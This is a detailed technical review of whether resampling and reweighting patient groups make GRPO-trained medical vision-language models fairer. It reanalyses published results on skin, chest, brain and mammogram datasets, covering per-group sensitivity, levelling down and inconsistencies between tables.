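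Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) asked in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* whether methods more complicated than data balancing were worth using. They used two image and two text datasets in which a misleading clue often goes with the right answer. In one, most land birds appear against land, so a model may learn to recognise the background instead of the bird. The groups were combinations of answer and clue, such as land birds on water, so balancing the groups also stopped the clue from predicting the answer.

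| Method | Worst-group accuracy, average of four datasets | Average without MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.5% | 75.5% |
| Balanced sampling | 78.4% | 81.3% |
| Discarding cases to equalise groups | 78.8% | 82.2% |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 81.3% |

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) keeps shifting weight to the group with the highest loss, the error score that training tries to reduce. Its advantage came entirely from MultiNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence contradicts another. Idrissi and colleagues call their balanced sampling "reweighting", but it changes the probability of drawing each case, so it is resampling as defined here.

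Their results also show that the benefit of balanced sampling depends heavily on when training stops. In a toy example, balanced sampling worked well at first, but the worst group's accuracy fell as training continued. On the real datasets, choosing the settings and stopping point by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy lowered balanced sampling's worst-group accuracy by 17.2 points, far more than it had gained over ordinary training. A developer who resamples but chooses the final model by its overall score may therefore lose the benefit.

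Discarding data worked surprisingly well in these tests. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that it can help a simple linear classifier when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme cases are fairly common. A larger group then tends to contain more of the extreme cases that determine the classifier's boundary. This advantage disappears when too few cases remain, as the poor scores after discarding heart scans illustrate.

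### What a later heart study found

In *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation*, Lee, Puyol-Anton and colleagues (2025) tested a much more extreme imbalance in the same UK Biobank data, with 15 Black and 4,221 White participants in training. Oversampling balanced the two groups in each batch. The median Dice score rose from 0.846 to 0.891 among 223 Black participants in the test set and barely changed among 469 White participants, from 0.896 to 0.894. The gap fell from 0.050 to 0.003.

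Sampling each Black participant about 280 times as often as each White one did not cause visible overfitting in a model trained to outline the heart. This is encouraging, but outlining gives the model feedback on every part of an image, whereas GRPO may give it only one right-or-wrong reward for a whole diagnosis. Fifteen patients could therefore be enough to train a model to outline hearts but far too few to train one to diagnose with GRPO.

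Inverse-frequency reweighting did worse, with the score for Black participants falling to 0.831 and the gap widening to 0.059. This fits the argument about variance, but smaller updates could also explain it. Lee and colleagues scaled the two weights to add up to 1, which made the average update about 140 times smaller than with oversampling. Unless they raised the learning rate to compensate, the reweighted model learned much more slowly.

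The study also shows that knowing the cause of a gap can help reduce it. The team's earlier work had traced much of the bias to image differences outside the heart. Cropping the images closely around the heart, without any resampling, reduced the gap from 0.050 to 0.028 and improved both groups' scores. On scans of 84 patients from a London hospital, the gap was 0.007 after ordinary training and 0.012 after oversampling the uncropped images. Neither gap was statistically significant, so there was little bias for oversampling to correct.

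### Adjusting the draw during training

Fixed resampling sets the shares from the size of each group, but a small group is not always the one that a model handles badly. Zhang and Chunara (2024), in *Leveraging vision-language models for fair facial attribute classification*, instead drew from each group in proportion to its average loss, and updated the probabilities after every pass:

new probability = 0.3 × group's share of the losses + 0.7 × old probability

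A group's share of the losses is its average loss divided by the sum of all the groups' average losses. If two groups start at 50% each and their average losses are 0.6 and 0.2, the first group's share is 75% and its sampling probability rises to 57.5%.

The method raised worst-group accuracy in recognising blond hair from 55.2% to between 86.7% and 88.1%, depending on which model had guessed the sex of the people in the training photos. In a task with little initial bias, the improvement was less than one point. Zhang and Chunara did not compare their method with fixed resampling, so the results do not show whether adjusting the probabilities helped. They also balanced only one demographic attribute at a time.

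A GRPO version could use the share of wrong rollouts in place of the loss, but it would still increasingly draw cases the model always gets wrong, even though the model learns nothing from them. The same would happen with mislabelled cases if the model kept giving the medically correct answer. Discarding response groups with identical rewards, as in *DAPO*, would avoid wasting updates on these cases, but the sampler would then have to rebalance the patient groups among the remaining cases.

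### What the GRPO tests disclose

Dai and colleagues call their combination of GRPO and resampling GRPO+RS. In the first version of their paper, *FairGRPO*, they write that they re-implemented the resampling of Puyol-Antón and colleagues on top of GRPO, and the later version, *EQPO*, adds little detail. They list the same training settings for every method, including 15 passes through the data and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Neither version specifies which patient groups the sampler balanced, what probabilities it used, or whether it repeated cases or discarded them.

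These choices could greatly change the training. If the sampler balanced only women and men, chest X-rays would still dominate every batch. If it also gave the seven collections equal shares, it would draw each COVID-BLUES recording about 143 times per pass. The paper's first version links to the training code, which may show how the sampler chose its groups. Without those details, a poor score for GRPO+RS could reflect the choice of groups as much as any weakness of resampling.

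## What happened when GRPO with resampling was tested?

Resampling did not make GRPO consistently fairer. In the experiment by Dai and colleagues, it narrowed the gap in true positive rates for two of three models, but widened the gap in false discovery rates for all three and lowered F1 for two. Only MedGemma has usable results from repeated training runs. For that model, resampling lowered F1 and did not narrow any gap by more than the variation between runs.

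### The shared experiment

Dai and colleagues trained each model on seven public collections at once. The collections hold about 280,000 records and cover five types of image.

| Collection | Images | Diagnosis labels | Training records | Test records | Patient groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | chest X-rays | 14 | 212,243 | 225 | age, sex |
| ISIC-2020 | skin lesions | 2 | 26,501 | 6,625 | age, sex |
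| VinDr-Mammo | mammograms | 5 | 16,000 | 4,000 | age |
| HAM10000 | skin lesions | 5 | 8,012 | 2,003 | age, sex |
| Hemorrhage | brain CT scans | 2 | 1,986 | 515 | age, sex |
| PAD-UFES-20 | skin lesions | 5 | 1,839 | 459 | age, sex |
| COVID-BLUES | lung ultrasound | 2 | 266 | 96 | age |

The researchers started from three existing models. Qwen-2.5-VL-7B is a general-purpose model, MedGemma-4B is Google's medical model, and QoQ-Med3-8B is a medical model from their own group. The number at the end of each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

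The experiment compared patients by sex and by four age brackets: 18 to 25, 26 to 50, 51 to 75, and over 75. It did not compare them by race. The youngest bracket spans only eight years, so some collections have very few patients in it.

Every method used the same listed settings, including ten rollouts per case, a right-or-wrong reward and no drift penalty. Plain GRPO and GRPO+RS should therefore differ only in how they draw cases. Fifteen passes through the training records come to about 7,800 batches and 40 million rollouts.

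CheXpert's 225 test records count as much in the overall scores as ISIC-2020's 6,625. The 515 brain scans provide less information than 515 independent scans would. The whole collection covers 82 patients with about 30 image slices each, and a model tends to get slices from the same patient right or wrong together.

### The main results

The table compares plain GRPO with GRPO+RS. The equal opportunity difference and the predictive parity gap are in percentage points, and lower is better for both.

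| Model | Training | Equal opportunity difference | Predictive parity gap | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B | GRPO | 9.09 | 11.39 | 80.45% | .2550 |
| | GRPO+RS | 8.09 | 21.56 | 73.99% | .2657 |
| MedGemma-4B | GRPO | 6.48 | 22.42 | 80.02% | .3123 |
| | GRPO+RS | 6.66 | 23.76 | 80.76% | .2843 |
| QoQ-Med3-8B | GRPO | 10.38 | 16.63 | 76.62% | .3008 |
| | GRPO+RS | 6.77 | 32.15 | 77.45% | .2767 |

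Resampling had its best result on QoQ-Med3-8B, where the equal opportunity difference fell by about a third and accuracy rose slightly. But F1 fell by 8%, and the predictive parity gap nearly doubled, so the reliability of a positive diagnosis varied much more between patient groups.

Qwen's accuracy fell by 6.5 points, while its accuracy gap shrank from 9.43 to 8.11 points and its F1 gap from .0973 to .0636. Its equity-scaled accuracy fell from 76.85% to 70.57%, so by that measure the smaller gaps did not make up for the lost accuracy.

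MedGemma changed the least. Its accuracy gap fell from 8.55 to 8.39 points. The clearest improvement was in the false positive rate gap, which fell from 4.82 to 3.48 points, and the clearest loss was in the F1 gap, which rose from .0795 to .0835.

The predictive parity gap is the only one of the table's four measures that moved in the same direction in all three models, and it got worse. It is also the hardest to interpret, because of how the evaluation treats a diagnosis that the model never makes. If a model calls every lesion benign, it makes no "malignant" predictions, so the share of them that are false is undefined. The detailed results count that share as zero, the same value a model would get if all its "malignant" predictions were correct.

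A few wrong predictions can then make the predictive parity gap very large. On ISIC-2020, MedGemma after plain GRPO labelled about 0.6% of benign lesions malignant among patients aged 26 to 50 and detected none of the cancers. This made its false discovery rate for "malignant" 100% in that bracket, and its average false discovery rate over the two labels 50.5%. In the youngest bracket, where it apparently never predicted cancer, the average was 0.7%. A larger gap after resampling could mean that the model's diagnoses became less reliable for some patients, or that it started making rare diagnoses in one group and not in another.

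Qwen's figure of 21.56 also looks too high. Combining the detailed results for the same model in the way that reproduces the other methods' figures gives about 15.9. The gap still grew, but by less than half as much as the main results suggest.

### How one image can change the comparison

Dai and colleagues define each gap by averaging a rate over the collections for each patient group, then subtracting the lowest average from the highest. Their published totals instead match a calculation that takes the gap within each collection, averages it over age and sex where both are available, and then averages the results over the seven collections, counting COVID-BLUES as zero. For Qwen after plain GRPO, this calculation gives an equal opportunity difference of 9.09, the same as the published figure.

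Counting COVID-BLUES as zero lowers every method's gap by the same one-seventh, so it does not affect which method looks best. The order of averaging matters more. If a model does worse for women in one collection and worse for men in another, these differences partly cancel under the written definition, but both count as unfairness in the published totals. Chance errors also widen the gap, because it is measured between the best- and worst-scoring brackets, and scores for small brackets vary the most.

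The scores for the youngest age bracket in PAD-UFES-20 are consistent with a test set of only eight images, seven with one diagnosis and one with another. Qwen classified the one image with the second diagnosis correctly after plain GRPO but incorrectly after GRPO with resampling. Because each diagnosis has equal weight, that image accounts for 50 percentage points of the bracket's true positive rate.

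Whether resampling seems to reduce Qwen's overall equal opportunity difference and F1 gap depends on one photograph. If Qwen had also missed that image after plain GRPO, its equal opportunity difference would have been about 6.2 instead of 9.09, lower than the 8.09 after resampling. Its F1 gap would have been about .062, slightly lower than the .0636 after resampling.

### What the repeated runs add

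Training involves chance, so two runs of the same method give different models. Dai and colleagues also report means and standard deviations that they describe as covering four training runs. These are the only figures that show how much the results vary between runs.

| MedGemma-4B | GRPO | GRPO+RS | Change | Sum of the two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity difference | 6.30 ± 0.25 | 6.97 ± 0.44 | +0.67 | 0.69 |
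| Predictive parity gap | 20.89 ± 2.16 | 24.55 ± 1.12 | +3.66 | 3.28 |
| False positive rate gap | 5.26 ± 0.62 | 4.78 ± 1.84 | −0.48 | 2.46 |
| Accuracy gap | 8.57 ± 0.03 | 8.77 ± 0.54 | +0.20 | 0.57 |
| F1 gap | .0753 ± .0059 | .0834 ± .0003 | +.0081 | .0062 |
| Accuracy | 79.38% ± 0.15 | 79.02% ± 0.15 | −0.36 | 0.30 |
| F1 | .3134 ± .0118 | .2825 ± .0052 | −.0309 | .0170 |

The last column gives a rough threshold. If a change exceeds it, the two results' ranges don't overlap, even with one standard deviation allowed on each. The predictive parity gap, the F1 gap, accuracy and F1 all worsened by more than this threshold. The equal opportunity difference also worsened, but by slightly less than the threshold. The narrowing of the false positive gap, which looked like resampling's main success with MedGemma, is well within the variation between runs.

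The drop in F1 stands out most. It is nearly twice the combined spread and about the same size in the main results. More than half of it comes from the brain scans, a collection with few patients, where F1 fell from .637 to .502. On chest X-rays F1 rose from .267 to .319, so resampling didn't make MedGemma uniformly worse.

### Why the two sets of results disagree

According to the paper, the main table also averages four training runs. But its figures differ from those in the table of means, so the two tables cannot both average the same four runs. For MedGemma, resampling raises accuracy by 0.74 points in the main table and lowers it by 0.36 points in the table of means.

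A possible explanation, based on the gap measures, is that there were two runs instead of four and the main results show one of them. The standard deviation of two runs is always √2 times the distance from either run to the mean. MedGemma's predictive parity gap after plain GRPO is 22.42 in the main results and 20.89 on average, a distance of 1.53. Multiplying 1.53 by √2 gives 2.16, which is the published standard deviation. The same relation holds, up to rounding, for all seven gap and spread measures in every row but one.

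The paper's first version, *FairGRPO*, also suggests this. It reports the same main figures for Qwen, and its results caption does not mention repeated runs.

The relation does not hold for average accuracy or F1, so the number of runs behind those columns is unclear. MedGemma with resampling has an accuracy of 80.76% in the main results and 79.02% ± 0.15 on average. The first figure is more than eleven standard deviations above that average, but none of four numbers can be more than 1.5 standard deviations from their mean, so the two figures must come from different runs or calculations. Since the tables differ even in the direction of the change, accuracy differences of less than a point should carry little weight, including the 0.83-point gain for QoQ-Med3-8B.

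In the MedGemma tests, both runs with resampling had a larger equal opportunity difference (6.66 and 7.28) than both runs without it (6.48 and 6.12). Having two runs per method limits how much this shows, because even if resampling had no effect, both runs of one method would score higher than both runs of the other a third of the time. With four runs per method, such a complete separation would happen by chance once in 35 times.

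The evidence for a difference in F1 is somewhat stronger. By a standard t-test, chance would produce a difference as large as MedGemma's less than 1% of the time with four runs per method, and about 8% of the time with two. Resampling probably lowered MedGemma's F1 in this experiment, but two runs per method would not be enough to establish that.

### A probable labelling error for Qwen

The two tables differ most on Qwen's accuracy gap. Resampling narrows it from 9.43 to 8.11 points in the main results but widens it from 9.92 to 11.26 points in the table of means. Taken at face value, this would mean that repeating the training reversed the result.

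The second comparison more likely shows the effect of Group DRO than of resampling. Dai and colleagues also tested Group DRO, which shifts weight towards the worst-performing group, and its results appear to be in the row labelled GRPO+RS. The overall means for Qwen include a row for GRPO+RS but none for Group DRO, while the matching results for individual collections include Group DRO but not GRPO+RS.

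Averaging the Group DRO results over the seven collections, again with COVID-BLUES as zero, gives a predictive parity gap of 19.62, an equal opportunity difference of 6.85 and a false positive gap of 6.44. These are exactly the three figures in the row labelled GRPO+RS. This row is also the exception to the √2 relation when compared with Qwen's main results for resampling, but it follows the relation when compared with the main results for Group DRO.

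If the label is wrong, Qwen with resampling has no repeated runs, only the single set of figures in the main comparison. The 6.5-point loss in accuracy is large compared with the variation in Qwen's other results, where the standard deviation is at most about 3 points. The one-point improvement in the equal opportunity difference is not large compared with that variation, even before allowing for the photograph in PAD-UFES-20.

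### How far to trust the result for QoQ-Med3-8B

The published means do not include QoQ-Med3-8B, so its 3.6-point fall in the equal opportunity difference has no standard deviation. The other models give a rough idea of how much this measure can change when a model is retrained with the same method. If the published means cover two runs, Qwen's equal opportunity difference after plain GRPO was 9.09 in one run and 6.77 in the other. MedGemma's, after a version of EQPO that infers the patient groups, was 11.56 in one run and 6.62 in the other, a difference of almost five points.

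A fall of 3.6 points is therefore promising, but it might not appear in a second run. The predictive parity gap rose by 15.5 points, which is large even for this unstable measure, given that it differed by 13 points between Qwen's two runs with plain GRPO. F1 fell by .0241, close to the drop for MedGemma, which makes it a little more plausible that resampling lowered F1 in both models.

Dai and colleagues trained QoQ-Med3-8B with resampling again with a different reward. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, a language model, rated the reasoning in each rollout from 1 to 5, and the team added this rating to the usual reward for a correct diagnosis. After 50 batches, the equal opportunity difference was 7.58 points and the accuracy gap was 8.95 points. The team ran EQPO under the same conditions but not plain GRPO, so the test cannot show whether resampling helped. The test was also very short, covering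 less than a tenth of one pass through the data.

### Other tests

A limited search found no other test of GRPO with balanced sampling of patient groups in a medical model, from 2026 or earlier, so the direct evidence comes from one research group. Dai and colleagues first presented the work at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop and then in two longer versions. Qwen figures carry over unchanged from each version to the next, so the three are accounts of one project rather than independent replications.

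Two related studies each change a different part of the method. *QoQ-Med* (2025), an earlier paper from the same research group, trained a model on images, time series and text from nine clinical domains. It used a form of GRPO that reweights the learning signal to balance those domains rather than groups of patients. *FairLLaVA* combined oversampling and undersampling to make patient groups equal, balancing race and age in separate tests, but it used supervised fine-tuning instead of GRPO.

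Independent researchers could run plain GRPO and GRPO+RS several times each on a single dataset with enough patients in every group, and report which groups the sampler balanced. The results would show whether the smaller equal opportunity difference for QoQ-Med3-8B and the lower F1 for MedGemma come from resampling or chance.

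## Does resampling cost accuracy, or does it find more disease?

In tests by Dai and colleagues, resampling both lowered accuracy and found more disease, depending on the model and the disease. Qwen-2.5-VL became less accurate on skin lesions but started to detect some cancers. MedGemma detected more disease on chest X-rays but almost stopped detecting bleeding in the brain. The overall scores average these changes together, while the detailed results for the two models report them by dataset and patient group.

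### Skin cancer

After plain GRPO, Qwen's scores on ISIC-2020 looked like those of a model that calls every lesion benign. Qwen was about 98% accurate and had a macro-averaged true positive rate of .500 in every patient group, so its equal opportunity difference was zero. Just under 120 of the test images show a malignant lesion.

The F1 scores confirm this. Suppose a model calls 1,000 women's lesions benign and 17 of them are malignant, which is the share among women in the test set. Its F1 for "benign" is 2 × 983 ÷ (2 × 983 + 17) = .991, and its F1 for "malignant" is zero because it finds no cancers. The average is .496, which matches the published figure for women. The same calculation for men gives .495, which also matches. Qwen therefore called essentially every lesion benign, and treated the groups equally only in that it missed every cancer in all of them. Its F1 hardly varied between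 repeated runs, so a single unlucky run doesn't explain the result.

With resampling, accuracy fell to 90.1% for women and 88.2% for men, while the macro-averaged true positive rate rose to .581 and .595. Dai and colleagues do not publish sensitivity to cancer, but these figures imply it. With two labels, the macro-averaged rate T is the average of sensitivity and specificity (the share of benign lesions that the model calls benign). Accuracy A is also an average of the two, weighted by the malignant share m and the benign share 1 − m. Solving the two equations gives

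sensitivity = [2T(1 − m) − A] ÷ (1 − 2m)

For women this is [2 × .581 × .983 − .901] ÷ .966, or about 25%. For men it is about 30%.

| Per 1,000 lesions | Women, GRPO | Women, GRPO+RS | Men, GRPO | Men, GRPO+RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 0 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Cancers missed | 17 | 13 | 19 | 13 |
| False alarms | 0 | 86 | 0 | 105 |
| Sensitivity | 0% | 25% | 0% | 30% |
| Specificity | 100% | 91% | 100% | 89% |
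| Accuracy | 98.3% | 90.1% | 98.1% | 88.2% |

These are inferences from rounded figures for a single run. Rounding could change the sensitivities by only about 0.2 points, and the counts reproduce the published false discovery rates. But if the test set has about 60 cancers for each sex, sampling error makes each sensitivity uncertain by about 11 points in either direction, so the difference between women and men could easily be due to chance.

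Finding some cancers therefore lowered Qwen's accuracy, because it raised about 20 false alarms for each cancer it found. The trade-off is worthwhile only if missing a cancer is at least 20 times as harmful as a false alarm. That may be true if a dermatologist reviews each positive answer, but it is less likely if a positive answer leads straight to surgery. Even then, the model misses at least 70% of cancers.

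The same calculation by age gives sensitivities of about 40% at ages 18 to 25, 21% at 26 to 50, 27% at 51 to 75, and 38% above 75. The equal opportunity difference across age brackets was zero when Qwen found no cancer at all. It rose to 11.5 points once Qwen detected some, which makes the model less fair by that measure.

### Brain scans and mammograms

Qwen also made constant predictions on brain scans and mammograms after plain GRPO. About 16% of the brain scan slices in the test set show bleeding, but the model reported none. With resampling, it found about 21% of the bleeds in women and raised false alarms on 8% of their clear slices. In men, it found about 11% and raised false alarms on 14%, so it was slightly more likely to report bleeding on a clear slice than on one with bleeding. The scans come from few patients, so the result for men may be due to chance. Still, it shows that a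 model can find more disease by giving more positive answers, without getting better at recognising the disease.

Resampling made Qwen much less accurate on VinDr-Mammo and brought little benefit. The task is to grade each mammogram from 1 (nothing abnormal) to 5 (highly suggestive of cancer). Reported accuracy fell from 87.9% to 68.6% for patients aged 26 to 50, and from 85.2% to 69.9% for those aged 51 to 75.

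The real loss was larger, because the evaluation treats the five grades as five yes-or-no questions. A wrong grade gets two wrong and three right, so a model that never gives the correct grade still scores 60%. After converting the figures back, the share of mammograms graded correctly fell from 70% to at most 22% in the younger bracket, and from 63% to at most 25% in the older one. The macro-averaged true positive rate changed little, from .200 in both brackets to .187 and .223 respectively.

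Accuracy can also rise as a model gets worse at recognising uncommon grades. In MedGemma's repeated runs, resampling raised accuracy on mammograms from 83.8% to 86.1% but lowered F1 from .219 to .185. A model that gave every mammogram the most common grade would have an accuracy of about 86.8%.

### Where the models moved in opposite directions

The table shows macro-averaged true positive rates before and after resampling for the five collections that record sex. A model that always predicts the same label scores .500 on ISIC-2020 and Hemorrhage, which have two labels, and .200 on HAM10000 and PAD-UFES-20, which have five.

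| Collection | Qwen, women | Qwen, men | MedGemma, women | MedGemma, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | .250 → .140 | .198 → .104 | .290 → .435 | .231 → .315 |
| HAM10000 | .216 → .225 | .234 → .228 | .261 → .288 | .249 → .316 |
| ISIC-2020 | .500 → .581 | .500 → .595 | .509 → .500 | .525 → .500 |
| PAD-UFES-20 | .374 → .493 | .311 → .386 | .325 → .336 | .316 → .301 |
| Hemorrhage | .500 → .564 | .500 → .484 | .722 → .500 | .596 → .521 |

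On CheXpert's chest X-rays, Qwen's true positive rate fell in both sexes and all four age brackets. Its false positive rate also fell, from 16.0% to 7.1% for women and from 12.9% to 6.7% for men, so it produced fewer positive predictions, both correct and incorrect. Qwen's clearest gain was on PAD-UFES-20, a set of smartphone photos of skin lesions, where true positive rates and F1 rose for both sexes.

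MedGemma's chest X-ray results are the best evidence for resampling. The true positive rate rose in every patient group, and average accuracy over repeated runs rose from 82.2% to 83.6%. The false positive rate for women fell from 7.1% to 6.8%. CheXpert's labels include "No Finding" and "Support Devices", so not all of this gain is better detection of disease.

Resampling clearly harmed MedGemma's performance on brain scans. After plain GRPO, the model's macro-averaged true positive rate for women was .722. Since specificity cannot exceed 100%, its sensitivity to bleeding in women must have been at least 44%. After resampling, its scores for women match those of a model that reports no bleeding. For men, sensitivity fell from at least 19% to about 7%. F1 also fell sharply in the repeated runs.

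MedGemma also made constant predictions on ISIC-2020 after resampling, in both the main and repeated runs. The loss was smaller on this dataset because, after plain GRPO, the model had found only about 7% of cancers at ages 51 to 75 and almost none in other age brackets.

Resampling therefore does not reliably make a model find more disease. It does not change the accuracy reward, which favours common diagnoses. Which diseases the model detects may also depend on the starting model, the choice of groups to balance, and chance.

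### Levelling down

Two of the gaps that shrank did so because the model got worse for everyone. On chest X-rays, the gap in Qwen's true positive rate between age brackets fell from 14.1 to 5.9 points while the rate dropped in every bracket. On brain scans, MedGemma's gap between women and men fell from 12.6 to 2.1 points, mainly because it stopped detecting bleeding in women, whom it had served better. (The averages over repeated runs list a wider overall gap for the brain scans after resampling, 11.8 points. This is probably an error, because with two labels the true and false positive gaps should be equal, and the listed false positive gap is 4.9.)

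MedGemma's chest X-ray results show the reverse. Both sexes gained, but women gained more, so the gap between them doubled from 5.9 to 12.1 points. The gap between age brackets also grew, from 9.3 to 15.7 points, although every bracket improved.

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell criticise such improvements as levelling down, which means achieving fairness by making every group worse off or by bringing better-served groups down to the level of the worst-served. In their view, this happens because many fairness measures depend only on how performance is distributed between groups. They argue that the field does not collect the evidence needed to justify levelling down in practice, and they propose judging fairness by harms instead. For a diagnostic model, this would mean starting from the missed diseases and false alarms in each group.

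Qwen's overall equal opportunity difference fell by one point after resampling. In the calculation that reproduces these totals, new detections on skin lesions and brain scans added 2.5 points, because the model had previously missed every case in all groups. Lower detection on chest X-rays took off 0.7 points. The measure therefore got worse when the model found its first cancers and better when it missed more disease on X-rays. Most of the remaining improvement came from the PAD-UFES-20 result that depends on a single photograph.

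There are reasonable arguments for accepting some loss in a better-served group. A small loss there may allow a larger gain elsewhere, as in the heart-scan study by Puyol-Antón and colleagues. A gap also suggests that the model could do better for the other groups, because good performance in one group is evidence that the disease is detectable. Neither argument justifies the narrower gap in Qwen's chest X-ray results, because no group gained.

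QoQ-Med3-8B had the largest improvement in equal opportunity difference, but Dai and colleagues do not publish its results by collection and patient group. The gap could have narrowed because the model found more disease in the worst-served groups or because it found less in the others. Its F1 fell, so the second explanation is a real possibility.

### Better recognition or more positive answers?

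Some of Qwen's tendency not to diagnose disease probably predates GRPO. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Kale and Bajwa, 2026) tested the same 7-billion-parameter version, without fine-tuning, on 6,048 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. The correct answer was "yes" for half of the questions, but Qwen answered "yes" to only 8.9%. It detected none of 432 collapsed lungs and none of 432 cases of fluid around the lungs. Qwen later made constant predictions on different diseases, so the evidence for a link is only suggestive.

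Kale and Bajwa also looked at the probabilities behind Qwen's answers. For collapsed lungs, "no" was always more probable than "yes", but ranking the X-rays by how probable "yes" was relative to "no" gave an AUC of .586, slightly better than the .5 expected by chance. On a second collection, in which radiologists had outlined each collapsed lung, a simple classifier trained on Qwen's internal features reached an AUC of .716. The model therefore had some information about the disease that did not affect its answers.

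Lowering the model's threshold, meaning how strong the evidence must be before it gives a positive answer, could make its answers reflect some of that information without further training, but it would also produce more false alarms. When Kale and Bajwa required a one-word answer from HuatuoGPT-Vision, a medical model built on Qwen, its sensitivity to lung nodules rose from 0.2% to 79.2%. False alarms rose by about as much, so the model was hardly better at telling X-rays with nodules from those without.

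Resampling may have had a similar effect on Qwen's skin cancer results. After resampling, Qwen answered "malignant" more often for malignant lesions than for benign ones, by 16 percentage points in women and 19 in men, so its answers contained some information about which lesions were malignant. But the model trained with plain GRPO might have had the same information in its probabilities, even though it always answered "benign".

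Researchers could test whether resampling improved the model's ability to recognise cancer or only changed its threshold. They would lower the plain model's threshold until it raised false alarms on 9% of women's benign lesions, the rate after resampling. If it then found about 25% of the cancers, resampling would have changed only the threshold, whereas a much lower figure would mean that recognition had improved. For a model that reasons before answering, they could apply the threshold to the probability of "malignant" averaged over several rollouts. This would take much less compute than training another model.

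### Errors that cancel out

Overall scores can also hide opposite errors in different groups. Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification*, point out that a model may overdiagnose one group and underdiagnose another while having a similar AUC for both. AUC can miss this because it does not depend on the decision threshold.

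The macro-averaged rates in the tests by Dai and colleagues have a similar weakness, because opposite differences in sensitivity and specificity can cancel out. Suppose a model has 90% sensitivity and 50% specificity in one group, and 50% sensitivity and 90% specificity in another. On a two-label task, macro-averaging gives both groups a true positive rate of .70 and a false positive rate of .30, so both gaps are zero despite a 40-point difference in sensitivity. The effect is smaller in Qwen's skin cancer results, where women and men differ by 1.4 points in the macro-averaged rate, but by about 5 points in sensitivity and 2 points in the opposite direction in specificity.

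Kurian and colleagues measured true and false positive rates directly, at a threshold chosen on separate validation data. They trained image classifiers to detect glaucoma on 3,300 maps of the retina and three conditions on 82,282 chest X-rays, running each experiment with six random seeds. The methods they compared included FairBatch, which adjusts the balance of groups in each batch during training. They measured the gap between groups by comparing the lowest group rate with the highest, for both true and false positives. The gap is zero when all groups have the same rates.

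| | Ordinary training | FairBatch | Change in AUC with FairBatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, age gap | .402 | .418 | |
| Retina, race gap | .398 | .320 | |
| Retina, sex gap | .261 | .253 | |
| Retina, average gap | .354 | .330 | −.028 |
| Chest X-ray, age gap | .335 | .239 | |
| Chest X-ray, race gap | .316 | .254 | |
| Chest X-ray, sex gap | .112 | .093 | |
| Chest X-ray, average gap | .254 | .195 | −.009 |

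On the retinal maps, the average gap fell by less than its standard error, while the loss in AUC was 14 times its standard error. The chest X-ray results were better, with smaller gaps for all three attributes and a smaller loss. Because AUC does not depend on the threshold, these losses mean the classifiers became worse at ranking patients. A lower threshold alone could explain Qwen's lower accuracy on skin lesions, so that result doesn't show worse ranking.

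Kurian and colleagues' own method reduced the average gap further, to .226 on the retinal maps and .127 on the X-rays, with AUC losses of .006 and .007. During training, it finds the group whose diseased patients get the lowest scores and the group whose healthy patients get the highest. It then adds a penalty that pushes those diseased patients' scores up and those healthy patients' scores down. The team chose the strength of the penalty partly by the same gap measure, on validation data, which gave the method some advantage on that measure. Still, the result suggests that training can target missed disease and false alarms directly instead of relying on a balanced batch to reduce them.

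### What a test should report

A useful test would report sensitivity and specificity for each disease in each patient group, along with the number of diseased and healthy patients used to calculate each figure. Sensitivity alone is not enough, since in Kale and Bajwa's audit MedGemma found 94.7% of cases of atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) but also reported it in 68% of patients without it. Researchers should also report labels such as "benign" and "No Finding" separately from the diseases.

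Researchers running the test should also report the threshold and how they chose it. Kurian and colleagues chose theirs to maximise sensitivity plus specificity, which gives the two equal weight. A screening programme might accept more false alarms to miss fewer cancers. For a model that answers only in text, the prompt and the training set the threshold implicitly, so researchers should report the exact prompt and, where possible, results at several thresholds based on the answer probabilities.

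*Evaluating the Potential Impact of AI on Urinary Tract Infection Diagnosis* (Iscoe, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial example from emergency medicine. At a stated threshold of 28%, the model overdiagnosed and underdiagnosed less than a proxy for physicians' diagnoses in every group defined by a combination of demographic attributes. The variation in performance between groups, as a fraction of the average, was only 0.039 for accuracy but 0.48 for the diagnostic odds ratio, which divides the odds of a positive result in diseased patients by the odds in healthy ones. Both intervals were wide, at 0 to 0.36 for accuracy and 0.14 to 0.81 for the odds ratio.

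Tests also need enough diseased patients. Kale and Bajwa used equal numbers of images for every combination of sex, age band, finding and correct answer, so differences in prevalence could not create gaps. They found no significant differences by sex or age, and calculated that their test could usually detect a gap of about 5 points. That calculation applies to their demographic comparisons, and measuring gaps for each disease separately needs more data. If sensitivity is around 50%, a test needs about 390 diseased patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap, but the entire ISIC-2020 test set has fewer than 120 cancers.

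## Does reweighting the learning signal work better than resampling?

Reweighting did better than resampling on most overall measures in tests by Dai and colleagues. Their reweighting method, EQPO, slightly raised F1 in all three models, while resampling lowered it in two. However, EQPO only partly balances patient groups, so its advantage could come from milder balancing rather than from reweighting. Qwen also missed essentially every skin cancer with EQPO, but found some with resampling.

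### From types of image to patient groups

EQPO grew out of domain-aware relative policy optimisation (DRPO), the domain-balancing form of GRPO in *QoQ-Med*. DRPO computes advantages as GRPO does, then divides them by a "temperature" for each domain, such as mammography or MRI:

T = √N × r̄

Here N is the number of cases from the domain in the batch, and r̄ is their mean reward. Dividing by T enlarges the advantages in domains that are rare or where the model often fails. DRPO then repeats this step within each domain, for clusters of cases with similar rewards.

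Large weights can let a few answers dominate an update, so DRPO shrinks the advantage of answers that combine a high score with a large drift from the reference model. It halves the advantage of an answer at the 90th percentile of this combination. EQPO's published algorithm omits this safeguard.

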